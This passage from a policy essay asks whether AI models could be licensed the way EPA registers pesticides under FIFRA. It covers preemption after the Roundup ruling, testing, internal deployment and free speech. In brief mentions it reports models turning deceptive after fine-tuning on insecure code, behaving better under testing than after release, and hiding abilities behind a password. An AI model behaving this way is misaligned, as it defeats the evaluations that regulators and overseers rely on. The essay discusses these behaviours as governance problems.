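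Jackson pointed out that in 1999 EPA approved a Roundup label with no warning about leaks. The agency then found that the product could leak or spray onto someone who followed the directions, and fined Monsanto for misbranding. The government's lawyer had told the Court that EPA does not bring such cases against companies using an approved label. The example shows that it has done so at least once, but not that Congress wanted juries to be able to do the same.

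Several kinds of claim are still possible after the ruling. The law firm Bergeson & Campbell lists some claims over defective design or manufacture, negligent testing, fraud and breach of warranty. Farmers can probably still sue over labels that wrongly promise a product will work, as in *Bates v. Dow Agrosciences* (2005), because EPA generally does not check efficacy before registration. States can also still regulate sale and use, and could ban a pesticide outright.

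These may be poor substitutes for people in Durnell's position. The jury that found for him on the missing warning rejected his claims of defective design and negligence, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. Monsanto says warning-based claims make up the vast majority of the litigation, in a statement in High Plains Journal's *High court sides with Monsanto on Roundup cancer warning label*. The company is still pursuing a class settlement it proposed in February 2026, so some claimants may be paid anyway.

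### Uniform rules or a lost check

On a favourable reading, *Durnell* lets an expert agency set one rule for the whole country. Bayer's *Post Durnell Argument Statements* warns of "a patchwork of 50 different warning labels" if states could add their own. Fairness also matters, because Monsanto could have faced federal penalties for changing the label as the jury thought it should. Juries hear one case at a time and have less scientific help than EPA. Unnecessary cancer warnings can also do harm, because users may stop reading labels that warn about everything.

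On the opposite reading, the ruling removes a check on EPA's mistakes. Jackson argued that lawsuits push manufacturers to keep up with the evidence on their products and update their labels. Durnell's lawyer said in the Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court split over Roundup cancer warning lawsuit* (2026) that EPA works with less information than the FDA and that its approval should not leave consumers with less protection.

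The glyphosate dispute gives this second argument some support. Roundup lawsuits made public the documents that revealed Monsanto's part in the retracted review, 17 years after the review appeared. Litigation also led Bayer to take glyphosate out of its Roundup products for home gardens, which Bayer said it did only to reduce the risk of lawsuits. But anyone who trusts EPA's cancer finding will see that as juries forcing a safe product off the market, which counts against the argument.

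Kavanaugh answered the worry about mistakes by saying that EPA has ample means of correcting them, and that anyone with new evidence can petition the agency and go to court if it refuses. But EPA may not answer. Environmental Working Group (2026), an advocacy organisation, asked a federal court in April to make EPA respond to its petition on glyphosate residues in oats, filed more than seven years earlier. Messina lists similar lawsuits over a 2020 petition on five neonicotinoid insecticides and a 2021 petition on 13 organophosphates. These delays, and those over Dacthal and the 15-year reviews, make the case for relying on EPA alone weaker in practice than the statute suggests.

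### Preemption is a separate choice

A licensing system does not have to block state lawsuits. FIFRA's registration requirement and its clause on uniform labels are in separate sections, so Congress could repeal the clause and leave registration as it is.

Federal law on prescription drugs has no equivalent clause. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court let a patient keep the damages she had won over an inadequate warning, even though the FDA had approved the label, because the manufacturer could have strengthened the warning without waiting for the FDA's permission. Makers of generic drugs must copy the brand-name label, so in 2011 the Court blocked similar claims against them.

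Leaving out a preemption clause may therefore not be enough to preserve lawsuits. If a company cannot obey both its licence and state law, a court may still find that the licence prevails. A legislature that wanted to keep lawsuits as a check could say so in the statute, and could allow companies to add warnings before the regulator has approved them. Congress would face the same choice in a licensing law for AI. It could also override state AI laws without creating a licence, as the Senate draft would do. Hjelmaas, in *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings*, expects other regulated industries to cite *Durnell* wherever a statute combines federal approval with a similar clause, so the wording of such clauses matters more than it did before June 2026.

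## Which assumptions of pesticide registration hold for general-purpose models

The case for licensing AI models in the way EPA licenses pesticides depends on six premises:

1. A regulator can define the product it licenses.
2. The applicant can list the product's uses.
3. Accepted tests can measure the harms.
4. The regulator can weigh the benefits against the risks.
5. Sale is the right moment to intervene.
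6. The regulator can find unlicensed products and stop them.

Several of these assumptions match the conditions for approval regulation that Carpenter and Ezell draw from drug regulation. They argue that the FDA can license drugs because it can identify each product and its maker, has established tests for the main risks, can see which companies are developing or testing something new, and deals with a manageable number of firms. Most of this is also true of pesticides. Carpenter and Ezell think the most advanced AI models currently fit these conditions poorly, but they leave open whether better tests or changes in the industry could improve the fit.

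### Defining the product

FIFRA covers substances that companies sell to control pests, regardless of how dangerous they are. A general-purpose model has no such specific purpose, so a licensing law needs another way to define which models it covers. *Certified Safe* uses the amount of computation in training. Developers would need approval for any model they planned to train with more than 10^26 operations, a threshold taken from a 2023 executive order. No model had reached that threshold when the proposal came out in 2024.

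The threshold soon looked like a poor guide to what a model can do. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that OpenAI's small o1-mini model, released a month after the proposal, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, although it almost certainly fell below the threshold. *Certified Safe* allows exceptions for novel designs, so a regulator might still have reviewed o1-mini. But outsiders did not know whether even OpenAI's larger models of the same type had exceeded the threshold.

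Part of the reason is that developers were getting large gains from reinforcement learning late in training and from letting a model compute for longer before it answered. It is also unclear whether to count, for example, failed training runs or the computation used to generate training data.

A law could use dangerous capabilities as the trigger instead, but Ball and Ramakrishnan object that this would give developers a reason not to look for them. Requiring every large developer to test for such capabilities would remove much of that incentive.

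Even with a good threshold, the regulator must decide when a modified model becomes a new product. Customers can fine-tune a model (train it further on their own data) or connect it to software that lets it take actions. Pesticide law offers a partial answer, because EPA registers each product separately even when several contain the same active ingredient. A regulator could treat the base model as the ingredient and each version as a product. However, evidence about a base model may not apply to its versions. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) cites experiments in which training a model to write insecure code sometimes made it malicious and deceptive in conversations unrelated to code.

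### Listing the uses

A farmer may not spray a pesticide on a crop that its label leaves out. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) argues that this sort of control suits AI systems built for one task much better than general-purpose models. One general-purpose model may write children's stories, draft legal documents, check code and screen job applicants, and a single rule for the whole model can't reflect the different risks of each use.

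A licence could still set conditions on how the developer offers the model. *Certified Safe* proposes listing these conditions on a "model deployment card" and making any other deployment illegal. A licence could also list forbidden uses, but this would reverse the default in pesticide law, which bars use on an unlisted crop until a company has supplied data on it. Any unlisted use of the model would be lawful until a regulator forbade it.

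Enforcement might be easier for AI models than for pesticides. If customers use a model through the developer's servers, the developer can monitor requests and refuse some of them, while inspectors cannot watch most pesticide spraying. This advantage disappears once people can download the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and run it themselves.

### Testing for harm

Wang and colleagues explain that a model is harder to test when it has no fixed task. Someone testing a system that predicts loan defaults knows what it is for, what information it will receive and which past borrowers defaulted, so other testers can repeat the test. Testers of a general-purpose model have to use sample questions, which are often unlike the work people give it. The results can also change with the wording of a prompt or a little fine-tuning.

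Toxicologists also rely on substitutes, such as rats in place of farm workers. Some AI tests already resemble ones a regulator could require. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a test in which novices attempt a simulation of the core steps of a biological attack, with and without a model's help. The difference in success rates measures how much the model contributes.

This covers one harm that people have already thought of. Carpenter and Ezell compare such exercises to the stress tests of financial institutions before 2008, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Some models may also behave better in tests than after release, and *Certified Safe* notes that a developer can train a model to hide its abilities unless the prompt contains a password. Pesticides do not have this problem. A laboratory can falsify a rat study, but the chemical will be just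 as toxic when EPA repeats the experiment.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, says that capabilities relevant to AI research are "getting harder to measure". Carpenter and Ezell think the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk is perhaps the greatest obstacle to licensing AI. This premise probably has the least support of the six at present.

However, licensing and testing can develop together. Congress first required safety review of drugs before sale about three decades after the federal government gained the power to act against drugs already on the market. Pesticide registration also began without a safety test. As Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge, the risk of waiting is that the worst harms from AI could arrive while regulators are still learning.

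### Weighing benefits against risks

*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that any safety evaluation should account for the benefits that a delay would postpone, such as faster diagnoses and new drugs. FIFRA is a better precedent for this than the phrase "proven safe" suggests, because EPA's general standard already weighs the benefits of using a pesticide and does not require proof that it is harmless.

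EPA weighs a pesticide's risks and benefits separately for each use, so it can approve a product for maize and refuse it for lettuce. This is harder with a general-purpose model. A developer cannot easily sell the model's skill in drug discovery without its knowledge of pathogens, because both come from the same weights. Filters that block dangerous requests partly serve the same purpose as a label restriction, so a regulator could assess the filtered version.

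An AI licensing agency would have to estimate how likely a catastrophe was. Lyons (2026), in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, argues that drugs and AI differ in this respect because a drug has fixed chemical properties and bounded risks, while people can use a model in almost infinite ways. Lyons concludes that certification would offer at most a false sense of security. This overstates the difference a little, since scientists still disagree about glyphosate's risks after 50 years of use. But EPA at least knows which diseases to look for and what dose people are likely to receive.

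### Intervening at sale

A developer can use a model for months without selling it. During that time, someone might steal the weights, or the developer might use the model in risky ways. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a developer using a powerful model to trade on financial markets. Companies do have internal models. *Anthropic Risk Report*, blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on a document Anthropic issued in August 2026, discusses two of them.

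A rule based on FIFRA's ban on unregistered sales would not cover the internal use that concerned Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, because nobody is distributing or selling the model. A faithful copy of FIFRA's experimental use permit would probably miss it too, because a model on its developer's own servers looks more like a laboratory test, which EPA exempts, than a field trial.

Two less prominent parts of pesticide law would be more useful. The exemption for small field trials depends on their purpose as well as their size. An AI law could similarly limit its exemption to testing, so a company that has a model write its software or run its research could need a permit. Section 3(a) of FIFRA also lets EPA limit the use of an unregistered pesticide by regulation where necessary to prevent unreasonable adverse effects. An AI law could include a similar power over models that are not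 for sale.

Both would take effect only after training. *Certified Safe* would require approval before training begins, partly to protect the model from theft. It still classes secret internal deployment as a "deep" problem, one that needs significant further work for licensing to succeed, and suggests whistleblower protection as one defence.

### Finding unlicensed models

EPA can trace pesticides through registered factories, dealers' records and the registration number on each label. AI development is also traceable in some ways. Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten US firms at the frontier, and *Certified Safe* argues that regulators would easily detect secret training because it takes a huge data centre. That argument is weaker if developers can build strong models with less computation, and o1-mini is some evidence that they can.

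It would be harder to catch a company that won approval for one model and then quietly deployed another. A regulator could order a company to switch off its servers, but could not recover weights that people had already downloaded, some of them abroad. Those copies could be used indefinitely, whereas farmers eventually use up their stocks of a cancelled pesticide. The premise holds fairly well for large American companies that sell access through their own servers, and poorly for models that anyone can download.

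### A model on EPA's form

Suppose a developer wants to sell a model, M1, that answers questions, writes code and carries out long tasks with software tools. The developer applies to register M1 under a law copied from FIFRA.

| Part of the application | Insecticide for maize | M1 | Can the developer complete it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active ingredient | A named chemical | The trained weights | Yes |
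| Product | The chemical and the other contents of the container | The weights, standing instructions, safety filters and tools | Yes, for one version |
| Label | Dose, crops, protective clothing | Access rules and forbidden uses | Partly, because nobody can foresee every harmful use |
| Uses | Maize, against certain insects | Any task a customer can describe | No |
| Test endpoints | Cancer in rats, residues in grain, deaths of bees | Help to novices in a simulated attack, success at hacking tasks | Partly, for harms that testers already know |
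| Exposure | Amount per acre and hours spent spraying | Number of users and what they ask for | Only as a forecast before release |
| Benefits | Better control of pests than existing products give | Gains in each kind of work | Only for a sample of uses |

The developer can describe M1 precisely, but it cannot list its uses. EPA estimates a pesticide's exposure and benefits from the uses on its label, so those later parts of the form would have gaps. The regulator could accept a short list of severe harms in place of the uses, but it would then be licensing M1 against those harms alone, a narrower judgement than EPA's.

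Timing is the other obstacle. EPA allows 36 months to review a new ingredient for use on a food crop. On that schedule, a developer that applied in January 2027 could expect an answer in January 2030. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* says that AI models often last only 10 to 15 months, so the developer would have replaced M1 two or three times by then. Some intervals between models are much shorter. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use in June.

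An AI regulator might not need 36 months. EPA must review more than 200 studies for such an ingredient, while many AI tests take days or weeks. But quick tests cannot show what happens when millions of people rely on a model for years.

### Parts that could transfer separately

Restricted use is perhaps the easiest part of pesticide registration to copy. Anthropic voluntarily did something similar when it withheld Mythos Preview from the public because it could find and exploit software flaws. It gave access to selected companies, including Amazon and Google, so that they could improve their defences. Lyons takes this as evidence that companies with reputations to protect will police themselves, but it is one case, and Anthropic chose both the restriction and the customers. EPA decides which pesticides to restrict, and states decide who qualifies to use them. An AI regulator could certify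 security teams in the same way, and a developer could cut off anyone who broke the rules, as long as the model stayed on its servers.

Data call-ins also suit AI, because they let a regulator ask about harms that nobody had thought of at the time of release. Their weakness is the deadline. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, the makers had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do follow-up studies. EPA waited even longer for the crucial study of Dacthal. With delays that long, an AI developer could retire the model before supplying the data. Data call-ins for AI would need deadlines of weeks or months, and permission to sell the model would have to lapse automatically if the data did not arrive.

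Conditional approval needs more caution. FIFRA allows a product to be registered before the company has submitted all the required data if a requirement is too recent for the company to have met. AI tests change so quickly that almost every developer could claim this exception. Short licences with a fixed expiry date, like the two-season registrations for dicamba, would be safer because developers would have to produce the missing evidence to keep their models on the market.

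A regulator would also need to see the evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied substantially on non-public material, including the company's own evaluation suites. METR saw some non-public evidence. Under FIFRA, EPA receives the studies and must publish most of the data soon after registration.

### Economic and political objections

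The most common objection to licensing is delay. EPA's record supports it, since the agency missed most of its deadlines for conventional pesticides in fiscal year 2025. Mark and Scher favour licensing but also worry that ordinary administrative procedure may be too slow for AI. The current federal approach is much quicker. In the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), President Trump refused to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". The order asks developers to voluntarily share certain models with the government up to 30 days before other partners get access, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. A month is long enough to run many existing tests, but probably not to design a new one if the results are worrying.

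Lyons also warns that licensing favours established companies, which can afford compliance more easily than start-ups. EPA's fee of about $1.1 million would matter little to a developer spending hundreds of millions on a model, but the tests and the wait would cost more. A high threshold would exempt most small firms, and FIFRA's data-sharing rules could help those that build on someone else's model by letting them pay to rely on the original developer's tests, as long as their changes had not made the results out of date.

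Political misuse is already a real concern. *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (Londoño, 2026) describes how the administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, from Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. Anthropic found the order too complex to enforce user by user and shut the models down for weeks. OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 after a reported request from the White House. Outsiders did not know what standard the models had failed to meet.

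Londoño opposes licensing, but concedes that a process created by Congress would at least provide public reasons and a chance to appeal. These events are therefore better evidence against unwritten discretion than against a statute like FIFRA. It is also doubtful that the executive branch could require vetting without a new statute. In *Scaling Laws, Rapid Response*, a May 2026 podcast, Rozenshtein, Frazier and Ball discussed why it lacks clear legal authority to do so. A statute would not remove the danger entirely, since officials could punish a company by leaving its application undecided.

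### Free speech

The constitutional objection is that a model produces text, so requiring a licence to release it may amount to requiring a licence to speak, which US courts call a prior restraint. Mark and Scher say that courts accept a licensing scheme for speech if it has clear standards, prompt decisions and judicial review, and if the government bears the burden of justifying a refusal. FIFRA puts the burden of proof on the applicant, which is the feature that most distinguishes pesticide licensing from a registry. Congress could not copy that feature if the safeguards for speech applied to AI.

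First Amendment safeguards may not apply to licensing AI models. Mark and Scher expect the amendment to protect the algorithms that engineers write and discuss, but probably not a model's weights, which are instructions to a machine. Courts have often upheld limits on what software does, and a content-neutral licensing scheme would not need the same safeguards as one that regulates content.

A ban on instructions for biological weapons would be harder to call content-neutral. The government would have to show that the ban was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Mark and Scher think the government could do so, citing *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training terrorist groups even in peaceful conflict resolution. When they wrote in September 2025, the Court had not decided whether software or the output of language models counts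 as speech.

### Regulating the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the company, which would avoid much of the trouble over thresholds and versions. Their example of a trigger is spending more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They accept that licensing individual products makes sense for drugs, because drug development is slow and a maker's actions rarely make a drug already on the market more dangerous. They compare AI developers to banks, where a failure of internal controls can make a safe product risky overnight.

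This approach covers internal use without having to decide when a sale has occurred. It also covers weak security, disloyal staff and combinations of models. For instance, a capable model without dangerous biological knowledge might be fairly safe by itself, but not if the same company also has a weaker model with that knowledge.

A spending trigger would miss a small firm that built a dangerous model cheaply. It also does not determine whether a particular model is safe to release, although Ball and Ramakrishnan would allow rules about models within the wider scheme. Congress could use spending to decide which companies need a licence, then require approval only for releases that pose one of a few listed dangers.

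Wang and colleagues would generally start from the use and its consequences instead. They would use technical triggers such as computation only for severe and plausible risks that other rules cannot practically address, and only where the benefits outweigh the harms. They point out that an attacker making a biological weapon still needs materials and a laboratory, so governments can screen orders for dangerous materials and license the people who handle them. Those controls would work even if the attacker used a downloaded model that no regulator had approved, unless AI helped the attacker find a substitute for the controlled materials.
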